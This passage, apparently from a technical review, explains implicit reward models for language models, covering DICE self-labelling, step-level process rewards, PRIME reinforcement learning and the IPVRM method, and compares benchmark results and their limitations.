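| Training | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.7% | 10.2% | 18.2% | 22.3% |
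| More DPO on old pairs | 5.0% | 1.9% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Model grades its answers | 14.1% | 13.5% | 21.8% | 28.0% |
| DICE | 20.7% | 18.5% | 27.6% | 39.1% |

These gains are large for a method that uses no new outside judgements. Chen, Liu and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on AlpacaEval 2, which may have inflated those scores, but the gains on Arena-Hard are as large or larger. Most of the improvement appears to come from the length penalty. In the first round with Zephyr, leaving out the original pairs barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 score of 19.0%, while leaving out the penalty lowered it to 15.9%. Doubling the penalty lowered the score almost as much as removing it.

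The experiment doesn't show that implicit labels are better than explicit ones for training the next model. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared how often the two kinds of reward agreed with GPT-4o, but didn't train a policy on the explicit model's labels. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on both kinds of label, without a length penalty, and the explicit labels gave better results. Chen, Liu and colleagues also saw no steady improvement from self-labelling beyond three rounds, and they warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse.

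### Step-by-step rewards from final answers

A long solution to a mathematics problem can go wrong at any step, and a single score for the whole solution doesn't show where. A process reward model scores each step separately, but training one normally requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd, a common automatic method, samples several continuations from each step and checks how many reach the correct answer. Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations.

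Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step rewards without this cost. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can score a partial answer by adding up only the tokens so far. Let $y_{\le t}$ be the first $t$ tokens of an answer. They prove that

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

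where the average covers all the ways the reference model might continue. The proof takes one line. The exponential equals $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so averaging cancels the reference model's probabilities for the continuation, and the policy's probabilities for it sum to 1. The reward for a step is the change in this value from the start of the step to its end.

The value lies between the average and the maximum final reward, depending on $\beta$. Suppose one in ten continuations earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.1, but the formula gives 0.16 at $\beta=1$ and 0.88 at $\beta=0.05$, the setting Yuan, Li and colleagues used. With a small $\beta$, a step can therefore get a high value even if it leaves only a slim chance of success.

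Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an implicit process reward model on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. The model chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three other models, ranking each by its lowest-scoring step. When it was trained with the DPO loss, its choices were correct 50.4% of the time on average, against 39.1% for a single attempt. The researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems, reached 47.8%. A variant trained with a simpler loss that needs no pairs reached 48.4% and used about 39 times less computation than Math-Shepherd.

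The result shows that step scores can be useful and easy to obtain. It doesn't show that the implicit form is more accurate, because none of the baselines was an ordinary explicit reward model trained on the same solutions. Running the reference model as well increased the total computation for writing and scoring solutions by 41% with an 8B generator and 10% with a 70B one, though leaving it out when scoring lost little accuracy. DPO training also reduced the share of problems the reward model itself solved from 45.2% to 25.8%. The one loss that improved the model's own problem-solving produced the worst reward model, another sign that a model's ability to judge solutions may not match its ability to write them.

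### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) uses these step rewards for reinforcement learning in a method called PRIME. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker marks the final answers. PRIME uses these marks to update the implicit reward model during training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME then combines the step rewards with the final mark and compares each solution with the others for the same problem. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved average scores on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the fine-tuned model. The resulting model beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks with 10% as much training data.

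Those comparisons include the benefit of reinforcement learning itself. A later study, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is a better test because it also trained models with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, using only the final mark. PRIME's step rewards made little difference. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, PRIME scored slightly higher than GRPO on two Qwen models (15.2% against 14.5%, and 34.4% against 33.5%) and slightly lower on two Llama models (3.9% against 4.2%, and 9.2% against 9.8%).

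PRIME also works only where the final result is either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents that take a series of actions, such as shopping on a simulated website. It trains the step reward on pairs of better and worse attempts. *AlignDistil* (2025) applies the idea to general preference training, using DPO's reward to set a target for every token.

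### Training on partial answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit step rewards to how they are trained. Training constrains only the total reward for a finished answer, but reinforcement learning uses the reward for each step. If a correct three-step solution needs a total of 3, the model can give each step 1, or it can give 3 to a formatting habit in the first step and nothing to the reasoning, and both fit the label equally well. The identity that Yuan, Li and colleagues prove doesn't prevent this, because it holds for any two language models, including untrained ones.

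They tested this on ProcessBench, where a reward model has to find the first mistake in a mathematics solution. Its solutions have a different format from the ones used in training. IPVRM is their own method, and the explicit model, Q-RM, is one they use as a strong baseline. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Starting model | DPO | Implicit process reward | Explicit | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
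| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

The two older implicit methods do worse than the explicit model on three of the four starting models, although all three methods were about equally good at choosing among complete solutions in the familiar format. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards rely on surface wording.

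IPVRM keeps the implicit reward but trains it on every partial answer. It divides the log-ratio up to each token by the number of tokens so far. Training raises this average if the solution ended correctly and lowers it if it didn't. A solution that ends correctly can still contain wrong steps, but over many solutions, partial answers that tend to lead to success should end up with higher scores.

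The improvement on ProcessBench suggests that the implicit form is at most part of the problem. IPVRM still computes its reward from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, yet it matches or beats the explicit model. Changing what the implicit reward learned to predict removed most of its disadvantage, although this isn't a clean comparison of the two forms of reward because the models also differ in their training objectives.

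In reinforcement learning, adding IPVRM's rewards to GRPO raised the average score from 14.5% to 16.3% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 33.5% to 36.3% for Qwen3-8B. The gains on the Llama models were half a percentage point or less. Also updating likely tokens that the policy didn't choose brought the Qwen scores to 16.7% and 37.7%.

The reward for an individual token is still very noisy. Gao, Chen and colleagues tried 2,500 possible next tokens and completed a solution from each. The token's reward correlated only 0.02 with whether the solution succeeded. They regard it as a nudge toward text the reward model prefers, not as an estimate of success. Updating the reward model during training is also risky, because most solutions to easy problems are correct and most solutions to hard ones are wrong. Without a correction for this imbalance, the reward model's accuracy soon fell to about chance, and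 the policy did worse than with a fixed reward model.
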